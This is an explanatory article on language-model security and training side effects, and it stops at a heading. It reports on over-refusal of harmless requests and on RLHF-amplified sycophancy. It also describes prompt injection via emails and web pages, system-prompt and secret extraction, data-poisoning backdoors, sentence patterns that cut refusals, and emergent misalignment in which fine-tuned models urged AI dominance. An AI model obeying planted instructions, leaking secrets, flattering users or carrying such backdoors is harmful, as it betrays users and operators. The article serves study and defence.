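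In a prompt injection, someone puts instructions into a model's input to override what the operator or user wants. The injection is direct if the user types it and indirect if it is in something the model retrieves, such as an email. Suppose a user asks for a summary of an email that contains a request addressed to the assistant. In the text that models train on, compliance often follows a request, so the request in the email makes the model more likely to comply. The markers showing where the email begins and ends make it less likely to comply. Both affect the same logits, and the markers' effect is not guaranteed to be larger.

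Models leak confidential text from the context for a similar reason. A shop's chatbot must attend to a confidential discount rule to apply it, and the same attention lets it quote the rule. An instruction to keep the rule secret only makes quoting it less likely. The rule can also leak indirectly, for example if a customer asks about enough prices to work it out.

Text from one user's conversation can't reach another user's through the network, because the weights don't change between conversations. But the software may put both users' data into one context, for example when a support chatbot searches a database that all customers share. The network then has no built-in information about who may see which record.

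### Style can outweigh the markers

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied how models distinguish roles in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They placed the same passages of web text inside the markers for five roles, then trained a small classifier to identify the role from the network's internal vectors. Because the passages were identical across roles, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers.

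They then wrapped real user messages in the markers for tool output. In four open models, the classifier still gave "user" an average probability of 76–88%, and never gave "tool" more than 20%. The models internally represented the messages as user text because of the way the messages were written, despite the tool markers.

This confusion also predicted whether injections would work. Ye and colleagues planted one fixed command in web pages and varied the text around it over 1,000 trials. The model obeyed the command 2% of the time when it registered least strongly as user text and 70% of the time when it registered most strongly. In another experiment, they planted text that imitated the model's own reasoning. Rewording the text in a different style while keeping the same argument cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. This is good evidence that style itself matters, at least in the models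 tested.

The classifier results may also explain why long system prompts become less effective. The later a passage came, the less strongly the classifiers identified it as system text, and adding more system markers didn't help.

### Training models to rank instructions

OpenAI's first remedy was a ranking called the instruction hierarchy. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to put system messages above user messages and user messages above tool output. When instructions were compatible, they trained the model to follow all of them. For example, they split a request for a 20-line poem in Spanish into parts, spread them across several roles and trained the model to fulfill the whole request. When instructions conflicted, they trained it to answer as if the lower-ranked instruction were missing.

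Protection against attempts to extract the system prompt improved by 63%. Jailbreak resistance rose by over 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. But the model also refused or ignored some harmless requests.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe OpenAI's newer version, which has a formal definition. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let C₁, C₂ and so on be the sets that each role's instructions allow, starting with the highest-ranked role. Then

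Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

For example, if the developer requires a table and the user asks for Spanish, a table in Spanish satisfies both. If a web page also contains an instruction not to use tables, no response can follow all three instructions, so the model should ignore the one from the page.

The definition doesn't cover every injection. A web page might tell the model to answer the user's question and also email the conversation to a stranger. Unless someone has written a rule against sending the email, this contradicts no higher-priority instruction, so the definition, taken literally, would allow it. Wallace and colleagues avoided this problem by treating every instruction on a web page as one to ignore, but a user may well want the model to follow a page's installation steps.

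Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5-Mini to follow simple rules that a program can check, such as never using a certain word. During training, a second model wrote, tested and revised messages meant to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule. Because GPT-5-Mini could score well by refusing anything suspicious, some tasks rewarded it for answering harmless requests that looked forbidden.

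After this training, GPT-5-Mini's score on OpenAI's internal set of fixed injections rose from 44% to 100%. Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the model on the kinds of tasks used in training, with bonuses for success. These testers could adapt their attacks to the model's answers.

| Model | Average attempts per task | Tasks broken |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 36.2% |
| After training | 52 | 11.7% |
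| After training, with a second check of each answer | 43 | 7.1% |

The training clearly helped, but a perfect score on a fixed set of attacks doesn't show that new ones would fail. The training also made the model slightly worse at ordinary chat, where its win rate against OpenAI's older o1 fell from 71% to 66%.

Other papers rank instructions more finely or make training data easier to produce. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels of priority and makes the training loss depend on how serious a violation is. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) takes pairs of text-processing instructions and runs a small program for each instruction. The programs' outputs are the two responses used in preference training, so no person or model has to write them.

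### Marking data inside the network

Another approach builds the distinction into the embeddings. In *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025), the surrounding software labels each token as instruction or data. Instructions keep their usual embeddings. For data, the network splits the embedding into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (3, 4) becomes (−4, 3). The word "delete" in an email then has a different vector from "delete" in an instruction, even in the first layer.

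The team fine-tuned six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on about 52,000 ordinary examples, none of them attacks. For comparison, they trained the same models without the rotation but with markers and a written explanation of which part was data. To measure separation, they inserted an unrelated instruction into either the instruction part or the data part of the prompt. A model scores well if it follows the inserted instruction only when it appears in the instruction part. The rotation raised this score by 12 to 44 percentage points.

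It also made the models more resistant to injections. The average success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark of indirect injections, but only from 45% to 36% on another. When Zverev and colleagues removed the rotation from just the planted instructions, the model followed them almost twice as often, so the rotation seems to cause the improvement.

The rotation makes a token's role easier to detect, but the network still has to learn what to do with that information. Rotated tokens take part in attention like all others, because the model couldn't summarize them otherwise. The experiments also covered only single exchanges with fairly small models, so they don't show how well the method would work in a long session with many tools.

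### How often injections succeed

Developers now publish how often prompt injections succeed, which depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. The table shows results from Anthropic's 2026 system cards, as reported by Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) and, for the last five rows, by VentureBeat. The shared benchmark has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, according to TechFeed. Anthropic developed it with the security company Gray Swan and the British and American government AI institutes.

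| Model | Test | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Shared benchmark | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Shared benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Shared benchmark | 1 | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Shared benchmark | 15 | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | Shared benchmark | 15 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Shared benchmark | 15 | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 1 | 7.0% |
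| Claude Opus 4.8, with safeguards | Coding, adaptive attacker | 1 | 2.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with safeguards | Graphical interface | 200 | 57.1% |

Whether an attack succeeds depends as much on the setting as on the model. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment but did badly when it operated a graphical interface. The attacker also matters: a single attempt against Opus 4.8 worked 0.5% of the time on the shared benchmark but 7.0% in the coding test, where, according to VentureBeat, the attacker adapted to the model.

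A tester can't calculate the risk from many attacks using only the success rate of a single attempt. If attempts were independent, a success rate of 17.8% would grow to 98% after 20 attempts, but the rate against Opus 4.6 was still below 80% after 200. This is probably because almost every attack fails in some scenarios, while in others one succeeds within a few attempts.

### Can the problem be solved?

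Ye and colleagues consider the weakness structural. They argue that models resist injections mainly by recognizing familiar attacks, so each new kind will work until developers train against it. Making a model quicker to treat text as an attack would also lead it to treat more legitimate requests as attacks. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

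The same article also contains the best evidence for the opposite view. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Attack success rates on the shared benchmark also fell by more than half from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, so training is making attacks harder. But Anthropic ran these tests on its own model, and an attack that nobody tried could still succeed.

The stronger argument that the problem is manageable relies on limits outside the model. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes Microsoft's FIDES, which uses information-flow control. Ordinary software tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks actions that its rules forbid for data from that source. If the rules forbid web page content from triggering an email, the software blocks the email even when text on the page has caused the model to try to send it.

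These limits can't make the model reliable. A planted instruction can still distort a summary, and strict rules block useful actions, such as booking a hotel that the model found online. But the limits cap the damage without depending on the model's judgment. If 0.2% of attacks succeed, an assistant that reads 10,000 hostile pages would obey about 20 of them. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the assistant is allowed to do.

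### Secrets in a prompt

A tester should assume that anyone who can send the model messages or write text it will read can eventually extract anything in its context window. In OpenAI's tests, gpt-oss-120b scored 83.2% at resisting attempts to extract the exact system prompt and 96.5% at protecting a password in the system message. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 99.3% and 98.2% on the same tests. These scores are reasonable for keeping instructions private but poor for protecting a password, because an attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once.

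A model's refusal to reveal a secret, or its denial that it has one, is weak evidence that the secret is safe. Wallace and colleagues deliberately trained their model to answer some questions about its system message as if it had no system message.

Confidential text can also leak outside the visible reply. A model can put it into a search query or another tool call, which sends it to an outside service. It can also repeat the text in its chain of thought. OpenAI advises developers not to show gpt-oss's chain of thought to users, because it doesn't meet the same safety standards as the model's answers.

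Passwords and access keys therefore don't belong in a prompt. The software can hold the key and let the model request only the action that needs it. The software should also check the user's permissions before it retrieves customer records, because once another customer's data is in the prompt, only the model's training keeps it out of the reply.

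## What do fine-tuning examples teach that nobody intended?

Developers want a model to learn the special tokens in a chat template as cues, but fine-tuning examples also contain cues that nobody intended. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chunky Post-Training* that such errors come from how developers assemble their data.

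SFT data usually combines many sets, each meant to teach one thing, such as writing code or correcting a user's mistakes. Each set also has accidental features. If the prompts in a coding set are unusually formal, a model can lower its loss by writing code whenever a prompt is formal. This link between formality and code is a spurious correlation, an accidental pattern in training data that a model learns as if it were intended. The loss doesn't penalize it, because the accidental cue and the intended one predict the same answers in the training data.

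### Searching for misplaced behavior

Murray and colleagues built a search tool, SURF, that needs no access to a model's weights. The tester writes a rubric describing a failure, such as contradicting a user who is right. SURF also needs a list of attributes, which are short descriptions of prompts such as "The query is in Russian". A language model extracted these from the SFT prompts of Tülu 3, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1 and whose training data is public. The search then works as follows:

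1. SURF draws up to five attributes at random, and a language model writes a prompt that fits them all. It typically produces 360 prompts per round.
2. The model under test answers each prompt.
3. Another model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it violates the rubric. Scores above 70 mean a clear failure.
4. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts and gives each attribute a weight, the sum of the scores of the kept prompts that have it.
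5. The next round draws attributes in proportion to these weights. The search runs for up to about 20 rounds.

Suppose SURF has kept three prompts, with scores of 90, 80 and 40. If only the first two ask for a yes or no, the attribute "asks for a yes or no" has a weight of 170 (90 + 80). An attribute found only in the third has a weight of 40, so SURF draws it less than a quarter as often in the next round.

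Murray and colleagues typically ran 15 searches in parallel, because each one tends to settle on a different kind of prompt. For each model and behavior, the table shows what percentage of the 75 final results were failures.

| Model | Unwarranted contradiction | Refusing a harmless request | Ignoring the user's other needs, such as distress | Unneeded code | Unneeded mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
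| Haiku 4.5 | 52 | 100 | 12 | 28 | 0 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 39 | 100 | 91 | 15 | 0 |
| Opus 4.5 | 9 | 1 | 39 | 32 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23 | 100 | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | 13 | 88 | 12 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 13 | 100 | 60 | 4 | 24 |
| Tülu 3 | 85 | 97 | 100 | 47 | 13 |

These rates are for prompts that the tool found by searching for failures, so they don't mean that Haiku 4.5 contradicts 52% of its users or refuses all harmless requests. A low rate could mean either that the model rarely fails in that way or that the search missed the prompts that make it fail. The attributes came from Tülu 3's training data, which may have made Tülu 3's failures easier to find.

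The failures often persisted when the prompts were reworded. Murray and colleagues took 45 top prompts from each of nine searches, reworded each prompt in 20 ways, and sampled 100 answers to each version. Except in the mathematics searches, the average failure rate was generally in the tens of percent, only slightly lower than for the original wording. Some failures did depend on small details, though. Haiku 4.5 wrongly answered "no" in all 20 trials of "Does 2+5=7?" but in none of the trials of "Can 2+5=7?" or "Is (2+5)=7?". Murray and colleagues found no clear pattern in which wordings caused the error.

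The tests used single prompts with no earlier conversation. When the researchers added the system prompts that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, failures became much rarer but didn't disappear. Tests of a product should therefore include its real system prompt.

### Tracing a failure to its data

A second tool, TURF, looks for the training examples behind a failure. It needs the training data, so Murray and colleagues could use it on Tülu 3 but not on the commercial models.

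1. Before any tracing, a language model writes ten short descriptions of every training prompt and ten of every training answer. An embedding model turns each description into a vector, and TURF sorts the prompt descriptions into 25,000 clusters of similar meaning.
2. For a failed answer, one model writes ten descriptions without knowing the rubric. A second model, which does know it, picks the ones most responsible for the failure.
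3. For each of these, TURF finds the 1,000 most similar descriptions of training answers.
4. It counts which clusters the matching training prompts fall into. The suspected cue is the attribute of the failed prompt whose cluster has the highest count.

Tülu 3 sometimes wrote code when a prompt merely used formal language. TURF found 831 matches out of 1,000 for prompts with "highly formal and elaborate vocabulary". The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses are in one coding dataset.

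A small number of examples can also affect answers they weren't meant to change. Only 220 of Tülu 3's roughly 940,000 fine-tuning examples taught it who had made it, but it sometimes claimed that the Allen Institute had made other companies' models too. Olmo 3 Think's 290 examples about its own identity could cause similar errors.

TURF's counts can't prove a cause. They aren't adjusted for how common an attribute is in the whole dataset, so a very common one might come first by chance. Murray and colleagues therefore changed the data and trained again. About 250 examples taught Tülu 3 to reject false claims such as the one in "When did James Watt invent the airplane?". The finished model also denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod, although he had. The error became rarer when the researchers removed examples with false claims, and when they added questions in the same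 form about real inventions. All the retrained models kept the intended skill, still rejecting over 90% of the false claims.

These 250 examples belong to a set of about 11,000 that teach the model to push back against users. Removing the whole set made the model less likely to reject true claims in general, so the sets interact. Testing each set separately could miss this.

Over 100,000 of Tülu 3's mathematics examples end with "I hope it is correct", nearly always when the problem has two numbered parts. Models trained without the phrase never wrote it, so the phrase didn't come from pretraining.

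### When formatting changes a test score

Accidental cues can also distort benchmark scores. One mathematics set makes up 6.8% of Tülu 3's supervised fine-tuning data. About 65% of the answers in that set use SymPy, a Python library for algebra, and 23% of the prompts use LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas. In the other mathematics sets, only 0.07% of prompts use LaTeX. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so it makes up the output of the code it writes. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX commands to problems from another source without changing their content, Tülu 3 used SymPy 50% more often and got fewer answers right.

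In a similar test, Tülu 3 answered 1,500 logic questions laid out like its data-extraction training exercises, which ask for short answers such as "YES". It wrote 70% fewer tokens on average, often just one word, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2 7B, the control, hardly changed, so the layout itself hadn't made the questions harder.

Later training doesn't reliably remove these habits. Direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning strengthened some and weakened others, and Murray and colleagues found no rule that predicted which. All three sizes of Tülu 3, from 8 to 405 billion parameters, had the habits. The retraining experiments covered only SFT, so they don't show how much correcting the data would change a model that goes through every training stage.

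### Answering by sentence pattern

Grammar can also be a cue. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) defines a syntactic template as a sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, name, verb in "Where is Paris located?". If questions about countries often have this form, a model may learn to associate the form with countries.

To test this, the team fine-tuned three OLMo 2 models on 21,606 facts from Wikipedia. Each type of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, had its own sentence pattern. The team chose wording that gave no hint of the topic. They then changed the words or stated a fact in the pattern of another type. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the smallest and largest models.

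| Wording | 1B, usual pattern | 1B, borrowed pattern | 13B, usual pattern | 13B, borrowed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93 | 42 | 94 | 40 |
| Synonyms | 91 | 40 | 93 | 42 |
| Antonyms | 90 | 41 | 93 | 56 |
| Random words | 24 | 25 | 13 | 24 |
| Paraphrase with different grammar | 53 | 44 | 84 | 50 |

Substituting antonyms changed the sentence's meaning but barely affected the answers. Using a borrowed pattern cut accuracy by more than half on the training wording, which wouldn't have happened if the models had only memorized that Paris goes with France. The larger model handled paraphrases much better, but only when they came from the usual type of fact.

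The models relied heavily on grammar, but they also needed words that made some sense. *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, an MIT News article by Zewe, reports that models often still gave the right answer to complete nonsense, such as "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" In the controlled test, however, sentences of that kind got the expected answer only 13–24% of the time.

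Shaib and colleagues found similar drops in released models. When judging the mood of tweets, GPT-4o's accuracy with synonyms was 69% for a prompt's familiar patterns and 36% for unfamiliar ones. This evidence is weaker, and the researchers call the GPT-4o results speculative, because they can't confirm what the model was trained on. They instead counted a pattern as familiar if the model answered correctly with it. Any model that answers inconsistently would then tend to do better on the "familiar" patterns, whatever the reason for its errors. The researchers also didn't test reasoning models.

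Sentence patterns can also affect refusals. OLMo 2 7B Instruct refused 40% of 1,000 harmful requests. When Shaib and colleagues began each request with an instruction from a set of reasoning exercises, which contain no refusals, the rate fell to 2.5%. Patterns from mathematics exercises had a less consistent effect, raising the refusal rate in eight of ten variants. An unfamiliar pattern is therefore not enough to weaken refusals, so a tester has to try several.

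### Broad misbehavior from narrow examples

Fine-tuning can also produce unintended behavior that doesn't resemble anything in the training data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. It also said that AI should enslave humans and suggested hiring a killer to a user who was tired of her husband. The researchers call this emergent misalignment, broad misbehavior that appears after training on a narrow set of flawed examples.

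To measure misalignment, the researchers asked eight open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and had an unmodified GPT-4o score the answers for harm. About 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original's. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

Three control experiments narrow down the cause:

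- Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code isn't enough.
- Models trained to comply with harmful requests complied, but didn't show the same broad misbehavior.
- Models trained on the same insecure code, but with prompts that asked for it (for a class on security, for example), also seemed unaffected.

Betley and colleagues conclude that the apparent intention behind the answers matters more than the code itself. Giving a student flawed code they asked for is ordinary help, but giving the same code to a user who doesn't know about the flaw looks malicious.

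Other researchers have reproduced the effect with different data. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised Llama 3.3 70B's rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Training that rewards cheating can also cause the effect, as the next section explains.

The training objective may explain why a model learns such a general lesson. A harmful character might have written any of the thousands of flawed answers, so a change to the weights that makes the model more like that character overall lowers the loss on all the examples at once. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites evidence that this broad solution is easier for a model to learn than a narrow one that affects only answers like those in the examples. Other studies have found internal features, including one for a "toxic persona",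 that grow stronger with such training and contribute to the misbehavior.

This kind of generalization doesn't require harmful examples. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* also describes a model whose apparent identity shifted after training on outdated names for birds. In an experiment quoted in Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026), researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the robot from the film *Terminator 2*. A filter for harmful text would not have removed these training examples, but when the model was told that the year was 1984, the year in which the first film is set, it adopted the murderous goals of the earlier robot.

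Emergent misalignment is hard to forecast in detail. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that it varies a lot between questions, although a model's internal vectors before fine-tuning partly predicted which answers would be affected. Betley and colleagues warn that their eight questions may not predict harm in real use and that most of the datasets are at least partly synthetic. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that flawed answers written by people caused broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

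### Traits hidden in numbers

Betley and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on only number sequences, written by a model that had been told to be evil. After this training, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers, especially when questions had the same format as the training prompts. But the sequences often contained numbers with dark associations, such as 666 and 911.

Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported a stranger result, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. A "teacher" model gets a system prompt saying that it loves cats, then continues lists of three-digit numbers. A filter discards any output that contains anything besides numbers. After a "student" model trains on the remaining outputs, without the system prompt, it names the cat as its favorite animal more often than before. Cloud and colleagues found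 the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but for only a few animals in Qwen2.5 7B.

One proposed explanation is that tokens are entangled, so making certain digits more likely also makes "cat" more likely. This fits a finding that the effect disappears if training skips the digits on which teacher and student would have disagreed.

Nief and colleagues argue that the effect depends on a particular training method. The open-model experiments used a LoRA adapter, which leaves a weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds a correction:

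W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B and A are thin matrices, α sets the size of the correction, and r is the rank, which determines how many numbers are trained. For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, an adapter of rank 8 has 16,000 trainable numbers instead of a million.

The transfer was strongest at intermediate adapter ranks. Before training, Qwen2.5 7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, it mentioned them in 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. When Nief and colleagues trained all the weights instead, the effect disappeared. A likely reason is that a small adapter can fit the digits only through a crude change that also affects answers about animals, while a larger one can fit the digits separately.

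The effect also depended on the system prompt. The student had trained with Qwen's default prompt. At rank 32, removing that prompt for the test cut the figure from 50.4% to 12.9%. Switching off the adapter only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt removed most of the effect.

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile way to pass on traits. This conclusion is convincing for the open models they tested but less certain for OpenAI's, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. LoRA is also very common, and products usually keep the same system prompt across conversations, so a company that fine-tunes a model with LoRA could meet the conditions in which the effect occurs.

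### How many poisoned documents are enough?

These side effects can arise by accident, but an attacker can also plant examples to change a model's behavior, which is called data poisoning. The attacker often creates a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. Ordinary tests miss the backdoor because they don't include the trigger.

Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the absolute number of poisoned documents matters more. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double that amount. Each dataset contained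 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They trained each combination from three random starting points, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of normal text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The backdoor worked if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. The researchers measured this by how much the trigger raised perplexity, where an increase of 50 means noticeably garbled text.

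The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Supplying 0.1% of the largest model's data would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

Clean documents hardly ever contain the trigger, so training on more of them does little to undo the association. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset any dilution.

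The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share in a test of another backdoor, which made Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, switch from English to German. The attack needed more examples when many of them fell into the same training update, perhaps because the model has to learn from them over several updates.

The same was true of fine-tuning. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success, and the pattern was the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

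The study doesn't show that 250 web pages could corrupt a finished chatbot. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether any pretraining backdoor survives realistic post-training, and earlier findings are inconclusive. The backdoors were also simple, and a more complex one, such as one that makes an agent misuse its tools in certain situations, might need more examples. Current models are also much larger than 13 billion parameters, and many are trained on far more text per parameter. Olmo 3 32B, for example, was trained on about 170 tokens per parameter, while the highest ratio in the experiment was about 40.

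### Why harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals

Fine-tuning can also undo behavior the model learned earlier. Suppose a company fine-tunes an assistant on thousands of ordinary customer questions with helpful answers. None of the examples is harmful, but none contains a refusal either. Training on them makes the model more likely to begin with a direct answer, and nothing in the loss preserves its tendency to refuse. Because the same weights also process harmful requests, the model may start answering some that it used to refuse.

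For example, suppose that for some harmful request, the token that begins a refusal has a logit 3 higher than the token that begins an answer. If these are the only two options, the model refuses 95% of the time. If fine-tuning narrows the gap to 1, the model refuses 73% of the time, and if the gap disappears, it refuses half the time. A company that tests the model only on customer questions wouldn't notice the drop in refusals.

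Betley and colleagues cite evidence that a single direction in a network's vectors can control whether a model refuses a request, which suggests that unrelated training could easily disturb refusals. They also cite a 2023 paper by Qi and colleagues whose title says that fine-tuning compromises safety "even when users do not intend to".

Betley and colleagues found that base models also became misaligned after training on insecure code. Base models have no safety training to lose, so the broad misbehavior can't come only from a similar erosion of safety training, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes. The insecure-code models in Betley's study typically still refused openly harmful requests but gave harmful answers to innocent questions. Testers have to check refusals and ordinary answers separately, because either can get worse without the other.

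Including refusals in the fine-tuning data probably helps a model keep refusing harmful requests. In the Llama experiment by Souly and colleagues, every poisoned example had a counterpart in which the model refused a harmful request that lacked the trigger. After fine-tuning, the models still reliably refused such requests.

### Does ordinary data cancel the effect?

Real fine-tuning data is rarely all flawed, and *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* cites an argument that training on narrow data alone is therefore an unrealistic test. Some results suggest that adding benign data solves the problem of emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues cite a finding that insecure code must make up at least 75% of the data to cause it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that training on 200 benign examples after the insecure code fully suppressed the misalignment.

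*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows that these remedies can hide the problem. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. The researchers also asked the same questions with a system prompt that told the model to format its answer as a Python string. With that prompt, and only 20% insecure code in the training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2% of the time.

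In another experiment, the training data consisted of recipes, and only the fish recipes contained poison. When 20% of the recipes were poisoned, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 benign conversations could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt hinted at code.

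The same explanation may cover both these results and the poisoning experiments. Training on more ordinary conversations makes the model behave better on prompts like the standard questions. But those conversations contain few prompts that resemble the flawed examples, so they do little to correct the model's behavior on such prompts. The Python format then works like an attacker's trigger, although nobody planted it.

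This also weakens one of the original controls. Models trained on insecure code that users had asked for seemed unaffected, but Dubiński and colleagues found significant misalignment in GPT-4.1 when the test prompts resembled the training prompts. The apparent intention behind the answers still matters, but it seems to affect both whether a model misbehaves and which prompts cause it to.

Mixing can still help. It often removed misbehavior from ordinary prompts, and Dubiński and colleagues found that it also made misbehavior rarer on prompts with the cue, though they describe their experiments as small and artificial. The benefit may also depend on the data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) added unrelated conversations to harmful advice about money, medicine and sports, and misalignment fell only slightly, even without any special cue. Bad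 advice looks more like an ordinary conversation than code does, so ordinary questions may act as the cue.

### Lessons that fail to stick

Fine-tuning can also fail to teach what developers intended. Xue and colleagues found that a model hadn't learned 15% of its training examples, meaning that it got them wrong in all five attempts after training. They attribute these failures to gaps in the model's knowledge, conflicts with pretraining, examples that contradict each other, later examples that overwrite earlier ones, and too little training on rare or complex patterns.

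Tülu 3 learned an overly broad idea of its maker's work from 220 examples, so the size of a dataset is a poor guide to its effect. Those examples were consistent with each other, and few others contradicted them. A rare exception to a rule is harder for a model to learn, because most of the surrounding data follows the rule.

However, the 15% may be too high because it comes from multiple-choice questions. A model could learn to write the right answer and still fail to pick it from a list, because it never trained on the question in that form.

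## What habits does training on rewards produce?

Training on rewards makes a model's high-scoring answers more likely, so anything that raises the score can become a habit, whether or not the developer meant to reward it.

### How a mild preference becomes a strong habit

In RLHF, the score comes from a reward model fitted to people's choices between pairs of answers. For each comparison, the loss is

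−log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

where r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, y₁ is the answer people chose and y₂ is the one they rejected. As before, σ turns the difference into a predicted probability. The average loss is lowest when the predictions match how often people make each choice. If raters choose an answer that agrees with the user over one that corrects the user 60% of the time, the difference between the two scores settles at log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

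Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyzed what happens when a language model then trains against this score. (Sycophancy is a model's tendency to affirm what the user believes, even when it is wrong.) In the ideal case, training changes the probability of each answer to

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) e^(k r(x, y)) / Z

where π₀ is the probability before this stage, k is how strongly training favors reward over staying close to the starting model, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the model at first agrees with the user half the time and corrects the user half the time. With k at 1, it ends up agreeing 60% of the time, just like the raters. With k at 5 it agrees 88% of the time, and with k at 10, 98%.

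The drift also depends on how often the starting model agreed. With k at 1, a model that agreed 1% of the time would end up agreeing 1.5% of the time, so weak optimization should cause the most drift on questions where the model was undecided.

Raters can also prefer agreement overall even when corrections get a higher average reward. Suppose they choose an agreeing answer over each of nine corrections 60% of the time, but over a tenth, much better correction only 1% of the time. They choose the agreeing answer in 54% of comparisons overall, yet the corrections' average reward is higher than the agreeing answer's, because the one lopsided loss affects the average more than the nine narrow wins.

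Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favor agreement. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and for each one they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As they generated more answers, the one they kept endorsed the mistake more often on the prompts where endorsements had scored higher, and less often on the others. A tester with access to the reward model can therefore predict, before any training, whether the model will come to endorse such mistakes more or less often.

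### The goblins

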